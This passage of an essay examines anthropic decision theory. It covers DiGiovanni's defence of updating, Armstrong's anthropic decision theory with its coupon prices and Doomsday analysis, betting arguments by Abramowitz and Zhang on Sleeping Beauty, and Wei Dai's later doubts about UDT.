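Cooper and colleagues find suitable beliefs about your location whenever the other party's behaviour varies smoothly with your policy. The best ex ante policy is then among those that CDT accepts. If the other party's behaviour can jump suddenly, sometimes no reasonable beliefs about your location will make CDT accept the best policy. So changing an agent's beliefs about where it is cannot always replace choosing a policy in advance.

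They contrast this method with theories in which the agent chooses a logical fact about what its decision procedure does, and so influences both its own act and the prediction. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares at MIRI, is one such theory. It resembles Dai's proposal of August 2009, but the resemblance does not establish that the idea came from Dai. In 2009 Yudkowsky already had a "timeless" decision theory, whose agents choose as if they controlled every similar decision process.

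### A defence of updating

In 2024 Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, defended combining EDT with SIA, or with SSA and a broad reference class, which is the combination that causes the trouble in the green rooms. A standard objection is that such an agent will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. In an example with stakes that fit DiGiovanni's version, Sleeping Beauty can bet on the coin on Sunday, winning $17 on heads and losing $14 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can make another bet, which loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails.

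The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 on average. When Beauty wakes, she uses SIA to assign tails a probability of 2/3, and EDT to conclude that she will win the second bet twice if the coin landed tails. She values the second bet at ⅓ × (−$19) + ⅔ × $12, or about $1.67, and accepts. But the two bets together lose her $2 however the coin lands, since on heads she wins $17 and loses $19, and on tails she loses $14 and wins $12.

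DiGiovanni replies that this depends on what Beauty can do on Sunday. If she knows about both bets and can bind herself, under EDT she should commit to refusing the second. If she cannot, she has only the second bet to decide on when she wakes, and she judges it a good one. He does not think she is choosing badly now just because an earlier self would have preferred a different plan.

He also argues that beliefs should not depend on a person's decision theory. If EDT requires you to keep the probability of heads at one half, and CDT allows you to change it, someone unsure which theory is right would have to adjust their credence in heads to fit their view of rational choice. Selfish and altruistic people might also need different credences. DiGiovanni thinks there are independent reasons to update, and points out that EDT without updating can fail by the ex ante standard too. Conitzer had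 described a case in which Beauty's wakings differ only in irrelevant details. She makes the same decision each time even though her evidence differs, and she can again lose money for certain.

The main reply in the thread compared the two theories to recipes for purple paint, one adding red before the blue and the other adding it after. Either recipe works, but adding red both times gives the wrong colour. Similarly, you can account for Beauty's second waking in the probability of tails or in the value of winning on tails, but you should not do both. DiGiovanni answered that SIA and EDT are not two recipes for the same thing, because SIA is about what to believe and EDT is about what to do.

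This is a fair defence of the credence, and the example of the students in the hotels supports it, since 90 per cent is the right figure for anyone who bets separately. It is less convincing as a defence of the choice, because EDT multiplies that credence by an effect that already includes the other copies, and acting on the product loses money. DiGiovanni can accept the loss only because he does not think an agent must act as its earlier self would have wished.

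Another commenter argued that agents who foresee such situations will make themselves updateless, so eventually almost nobody will update, which would be strange if updating were correct. DiGiovanni replied that those agents would be keeping commitments made by their predecessors, and that he had no such commitment to keep. If Psy-Kosh's twenty people could bind themselves at their meeting, he and Yudkowsky would therefore both advise them to agree to refuse the deal. The two would disagree about someone who first hears of the deal when already holding a green marble.

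## Sleeping Beauty and Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

Sleeping Beauty knows the rules on Sunday, so she can decide then what to do each time she wakes. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, started from cases like hers when he developed anthropic decision theory (ADT) in a 2011 paper, which he revised in 2017. He describes ADT as the anthropic version of UDT, and in *Publication of “Anthropic Decision Theory”* adds that it rests on fewer and more natural assumptions. To apply ADT, Beauty needs only the probabilities an outsider would assign to the coin flip, her own values, and the knowledge that her copies will choose as she does.

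### The price of a coupon

Each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Armstrong finds that the most she should pay depends on how she values her two wakings.

Suppose she adds up what happens at all of them. If her policy is to pay £x, she loses x once on heads and gains 1 − x twice on tails. On Sunday the policy is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

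which is positive as long as x is below 2/3. She should therefore pay up to £2/3, or about 67p. The same price suits a Beauty who cares only about some cause, such as making paperclips, and would spend all the winnings on it.

Now suppose she thinks of her Monday and Tuesday selves as two people and cares about their average welfare. The average gain on tails is 1 − x, so the policy is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x,

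and she should pay no more than 50p. These are the prices that a thirder and a halfer would pay if each considered one coupon in isolation, but both Beauties have used a probability of one half throughout.

The averager's price changes if she also cares about other people. With n outsiders in the population, the coupons raise average welfare by 2(1 − x)/(2 + n) on tails and lower it by x/(1 + n) on heads. She breaks even at

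x = 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n).

This is 50p with no outsiders, 57p with one and 64p with eight, and it approaches 67p as n grows. In the incubator example, which also had eight bystanders, SSA gave heads a credence of about 0.36 and tails about 0.64. The coupon's value in pence matches SSA's percentage credence in tails for any number of outsiders, so the choice of a reference class becomes a choice of whom to care about. That is some progress, because people can give reasons for caring about one group and not another. But Yudkowsky's objection to averaging applies here too, since the presence of strangers whom the bet does not affect makes the coupon worth more to Beauty.

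### Selfish copies

Selfishness is harder to define than altruism when there are copies. Armstrong uses the incubator and calls the two people it can create Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Both exist if the coin lands tails, but only one exists if it lands heads, with an equal chance of being either. The table shows the value of buying the coupon to a selfish Sleeping Beauty under two views of what makes someone her.

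| Outcome | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | ¼ | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | ¼ | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | ½ | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price | | £2/3 | £1/2 |

The physically selfish agent identifies with one particular body and does not care what happens in a world where only Snow White exists. The psychologically selfish agent identifies with whoever has her mind, so if the coin lands heads, she counts the loss whichever woman exists. If it lands tails, both agents ignore the other woman's coupon.

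The higher price looks doubtful. A selfish person reaches it only by including a world in which she was never created, even though she is awake and looking at the coupon. Armstrong himself doubts that anyone can reason from behind a veil of ignorance that hides their own existence. He concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept, and that we should work out what counts as the same person from an agent's preferences rather than the other way round. So there is no single answer for someone who simply wants to know what she stands to gain.

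### Three principles, and agents who are not identical

Armstrong derives the prices from three principles. Under the least controversial, anthropic diachronic consistency, an agent can commit her future selves to a decision unless they will forget the commitment or want different things. This principle is all Beauty needs on Sunday if she adds or averages. In the incubator, nobody exists beforehand to make a commitment, so Armstrong adds the principle that a problem's history should not affect the choice ("irrelevant outside details"). He argues that if Beauty woke with no memory of Sunday, she would have no reason to pay to get it back.

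Selfish copies want different things, so they cannot rely on a shared commitment. For them Armstrong uses the principle of "irrelevant inside details", under which agents should choose the same way in two problems if both allow the same joint decisions and give each agent the same payoffs. A causal decision theorist can object that this lets each copy count on the others to match her choice. Armstrong replies that even a causal decision theorist would want everyone else, including her own future copies, to obey the principle. She would, but that does not by itself give her a reason to obey it.

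To cover agents who are not identical, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the decisions that two agents can jointly reach. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. For exact copies, "we will choose alike" is self-confirming, but "we will choose differently" is not, because two copies who both believed it would reason the same way and choose alike. An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would also accept it, then maximises expected utility on that assumption, using the outsider's probabilities.

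In Armstrong's example, Beauty and her copy each want money for the same cause, but each has an independent 50 per cent chance of valuing a coupon at 5p more than its face value, perhaps because she likes the colour. If the price is below 67p, both can assume that they will choose alike, and both buy. At 69p that assumption could turn out false, because an agent who made it would buy if she liked the colour and refuse if she did not. Without the assumption, each agent considers only her own coupon, which is worth at most 55p to her, so both refuse, and they choose alike only because neither assumed that they would.

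This part of the theory is less complete. Different agents may prefer different linkings, and then they have to bargain over who gains most. Armstrong sets aside both this problem and linkings that are only probably true, so he does not present the extended theory as the ideal way to choose.

### Larger universes and the Doomsday coupon

Armstrong's version of the Presumptuous Philosopher has a trillion observers in the smaller universe and a trillion trillion trillion in the larger one. The ratio is 10²⁴, whereas Dai used 10¹². Armstrong points out that the number of philosophers also matters. If each universe contained exactly one, the philosopher would be 10²⁴ times more likely to exist in the larger universe but also 10²⁴ times less likely to be the philosopher there, and the two effects would cancel. He therefore assumes one philosopher in the smaller universe and 10²⁴ in the larger.

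An altruist who adds up welfare will risk almost £10²⁴ on a bet that pays £1 if the larger universe is real, because in that universe 10²⁴ philosophers each win £1. Armstrong finds this no stranger than any other case in which an agent multiplies a small probability by a huge benefit. A selfish philosopher counts only his own pound, so he bets at even odds. If some philosophers are selfish and others are altruistic, they will choose differently, so the altruists cannot treat the selfish philosophers' bets as linked to their own.

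However, the philosopher would accept even odds only if he were psychologically selfish. A physically selfish philosopher would count the smaller universe only if he were its single philosopher, which has a chance of one in 10²⁴, so he would accept the same enormous odds as the altruist. Armstrong's answer to the paradox therefore depends on a definition of selfishness that his discussion left unsettled.

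He treats the Doomsday Argument as a choice between two coupons. One pays £1 if event X happens, which would ensure humanity's survival. The other pays £1 if event Y happens, which is equally likely but has nothing to do with survival. Suppose that each event has a probability of one half, and that ten people will ever live if X happens but only two if it does not. A pound for one person raises the average by 10p in a population of ten and by 50p in a population of two. To someone who cares about average welfare, the coupons are worth:

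- on X: ½ × 10p = 5p
- on Y: ½ × (½ × 10p + ½ × 50p) = 15p

The averager chooses Y, as if survival had a probability of 1/6. SSA assigns survival the same probability from the perspective of one of the first two people born, because that birth rank is five times as likely in the smaller population. But the averager still thinks survival has a probability of one half, and prefers Y because a pound raises average welfare more when there are fewer people. Someone who cares about total welfare values both coupons at 50p. Armstrong concludes that the apparent fear of doom results from averaging welfare, and that nobody has reason to expect extinction more than the ordinary evidence suggests.

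### Is credence the wrong tool?

Armstrong shows how to choose without a credence about self-location, and he also thinks probability is the wrong tool for these cases. If the experimenters repeat the experiment many times and Beauty always guesses heads, she is right in half of the experiments but at only a third of her wakings, so long-run frequencies do not favour either answer. People did not evolve with any experience of duplication, so their intuitions about it are unreliable. Dutch book arguments, which test beliefs by looking for bets that would guarantee a loss, normally give strong reasons to have particular credences. But he argues that in these cases they cannot be used to decide between SSA and SIA without assuming how much the copies value one another.

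Armstrong is right that the prices Beauty would pay do not reveal what she believes, whether she is betting on the coin or the day. A coupon that pays £1 if it is Monday is worth up to 67p to a Beauty who adds and 75p to one who averages, which again match the thirder's and halfer's credences. But it does not follow that Beauty has no correct credence. A person who hates risk might pay only 40p for a coupon on a fair coin, and nobody would conclude that the coin had no probability of landing heads. Beauty may also wonder whether it is Monday when she has nothing to buy, and ADT does not answer that question.

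Other writers still try to settle the credence by means of bets. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, argues for 1/3 by changing what Beauty is trying to achieve. At each waking she stakes a fraction b of her wealth on tails at even odds, and she wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible over many experiments. Staking everything would give the highest average winnings, but the first loss would ruin her. Her wealth is multiplied by 1 − b on heads and by (1 + b)² on tails, so on Sunday she should maximise

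½ log(1 − b) + log(1 + b),

which is highest when b = 1/3. A thirder who considers a single waking maximises ⅓ log(1 − b) + ⅔ log(1 + b). This is two-thirds of the Sunday expression, so she bets exactly as she had planned.

Abramowitz also proves that no set of bets can guarantee a loss to a thirder who accepts only bets that make her wealth grow by this measure. A halfer who follows the same rule can be led into a sure loss. Suppose she is offered a bet on Sunday that doubles her wealth on tails and cuts it by 34 per cent on heads, and a bet at each waking that raises her wealth by 50 per cent on heads and cuts it by 33 per cent on tails. She accepts both, since 2 × 0.66 and 1.5 × 0.67 both exceed one. She ends with 0.66 × 1.5 = 0.99 of her wealth on heads, and 2 × 0.67² ≈ 0.90 on tails.

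The halfer in this example judges each waking bet as though it were the only one. If she accounted for accepting it twice on tails, she would compare 1.5 × 0.67² ≈ 0.67 with 1 and refuse. The result also depends on Tuesday's Beauty being able to stake Monday's winnings, so it assumes the shared interest that Armstrong says such arguments rely on.

Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, uses similar bets to defend 1/2. On Sunday Beauty can bet £15 on tails, and at each waking she can bet £10 on heads, both at even odds with a few pennies added to make the bets attractive. A halfer who follows CDT accepts every bet and loses about £5 however the coin lands. A halfer who follows EDT sees that the waking bets would lose her about £20 in total on tails, so she refuses them. Zhang thinks EDT suits the problem better, partly because on Monday Beauty has not yet made Tuesday's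 decision, so she should not treat it as fixed. Since a thirder who follows EDT can face a certain loss on other bets, Zhang concludes that the answer is 1/2.

Abramowitz gets 1/3 for a Beauty who judges each waking separately, and Zhang gets 1/2 for one who counts both wakings when she chooses. Armstrong would expect both results.

Zhang also has arguments that do not depend on bets, but they have problems too. In Michael Titelbaum's "Technicolor Beauty", a friend rolls a die to decide whether to show Beauty red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. If she sees red, she can rule out one of the two equally likely heads cases but neither of the tails cases, so her credence in heads becomes 1/3. The same happens if she sees blue. Titelbaum infers that her credence should have been 1/3 all along. Zhang objects that red and blue are not exclusive alternatives, since on tails Beauty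 sees both. But she sees only one colour at each waking. On Zhang's view, she would wake with a credence of 1/2, knowing that she was about to see a piece of paper and that either colour would lower her credence to 1/3, and it is hard to see why she should wait for the paper before lowering it.

### Would copied people observe real frequencies?

Some readers thought that UDT mostly hid the problem of anthropic reasoning. One LessWrong commenter found this ironic, since Dai had invented UDT to understand such reasoning. The commenter argued that if you went through many experiments that copied you, you would observe some long-run frequency of ending up as one copy or another. The commenter thought there should be a fact about what that frequency would be, and that UDT does not supply it.

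Dai answered that the 2009 post had openly turned anthropic problems into ethical ones, and doubted that such frequencies would be much use. In each round of Dai's thought experiment, the experimenter copies a subject, A, to make B and C, and all three guess whether they are A before they learn their labels. Each correct guess earns a cake for a further copy. The experimenter then deletes everyone except A and starts again. The survivor remembers being A every time, but "not A" is the better guess because it earns two cakes a round instead of one.

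The commenter called this cheating. If someone tosses a coin and kills you whenever it lands heads, you will remember only tails, but you would still have been right to assign each result a probability of one half. This is a fair reply, since Dai's example deletes the people whose memories would have corrected the record. But it leaves open how to count those people if they live, and the commenter admitted to not knowing.

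The 2018 post *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* tries to give these frequencies a role within UDT. Suppose an event with a one in eleven chance results in 100 copies of you, and otherwise you stay as you are. You can choose either for every copy to get a dollar if the event happens, or to get a dollar yourself if it does not. SIA gives odds of 10 to 1 that you will find yourself among the copies, and SSA gives odds of 10 to 1 that you will not. Everyone keeps their memories and plays again for many rounds.

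The post describes a UDT agent that weights each copy's welfare by the average of its SSA and SIA weights. Suppose one copy remembers five rounds with copying and three without. This history is 10⁵/10³ = 100 times more probable under SIA than under SSA. The copy's choices therefore mostly affect descendants with a large SIA weight and a small SSA weight, so it bets on copying, as someone using SIA would. A copy with the opposite history bets as someone using SSA would. Each copy behaves as if it had learned from experience which rule is true, although the agent never changes its original policy.

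The post is too hopeful in suggesting that our own evidence might already strongly favour one rule, which would undermine the view, popular on LessWrong, that there is no unique answer. The agent can "learn" only because its values started as an even mixture of the two rules. An agent that valued copies purely by SSA would bet against copying after any history. Copies with opposite memories also exist side by side, each apparently learning a different lesson, and the post concedes that nobody can tell from a neutral standpoint what they are learning. So the answer still depends on a choice of values, made in setting the agent's initial mixture.

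### Dai's doubts in 2023

In 2009 the link between anthropic reasoning and ethics had seemed to Dai to be on the right track, but by September 2023, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track at all. One problem Dai listed was that treating different approaches to anthropic reasoning as different preferences "seems to sidestep the problem". Dai asked where these preferences are supposed to come from, even if the treatment is correct. A commenter had made much the same complaint under the 2009 post.

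Indexical values, which refer to "me" or "now", raise another problem. Before someone copies you, you may want both of the resulting people to do well. Afterwards, each may want the only chocolate bar for itself. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to change its values in advance, so such values are not stable under reflection. UDT avoids the problem by giving the agent a utility function over whole worlds. Such a function can favour one copy over another, but that preference cannot change when a copy learns which one it is. People do seem to have values that change in this way, and Dai did not know what they should do about them.

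One commenter replied that people should commit to caring about their copies, and compared failing to do so to the impatience that makes someone break today's resolutions tomorrow. The commenter thought rational agents would negotiate such conflicts away. This works for someone who can commit before the copying, but it gives no obvious reason to share to a copy who already has the chocolate and cares only about itself.

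Dai also suggested that MIRI had perhaps been wrong to present functional decision theory, its variant of UDT, as a clear advance. Academic philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had said that this work made decision theory more puzzling than anyone had realised. Dai then withdrew the criticism as probably unfair, having raised no objection when MIRI sent drafts for review. Early on, UDT had seemed to solve several problems at once, including anthropic reasoning, and nobody yet knew how long the remaining ones would stay open. The commenter argued that later work had largely supported the intuition behind UDT, but Dai was not persuaded and still considered most of the problems "wide open".
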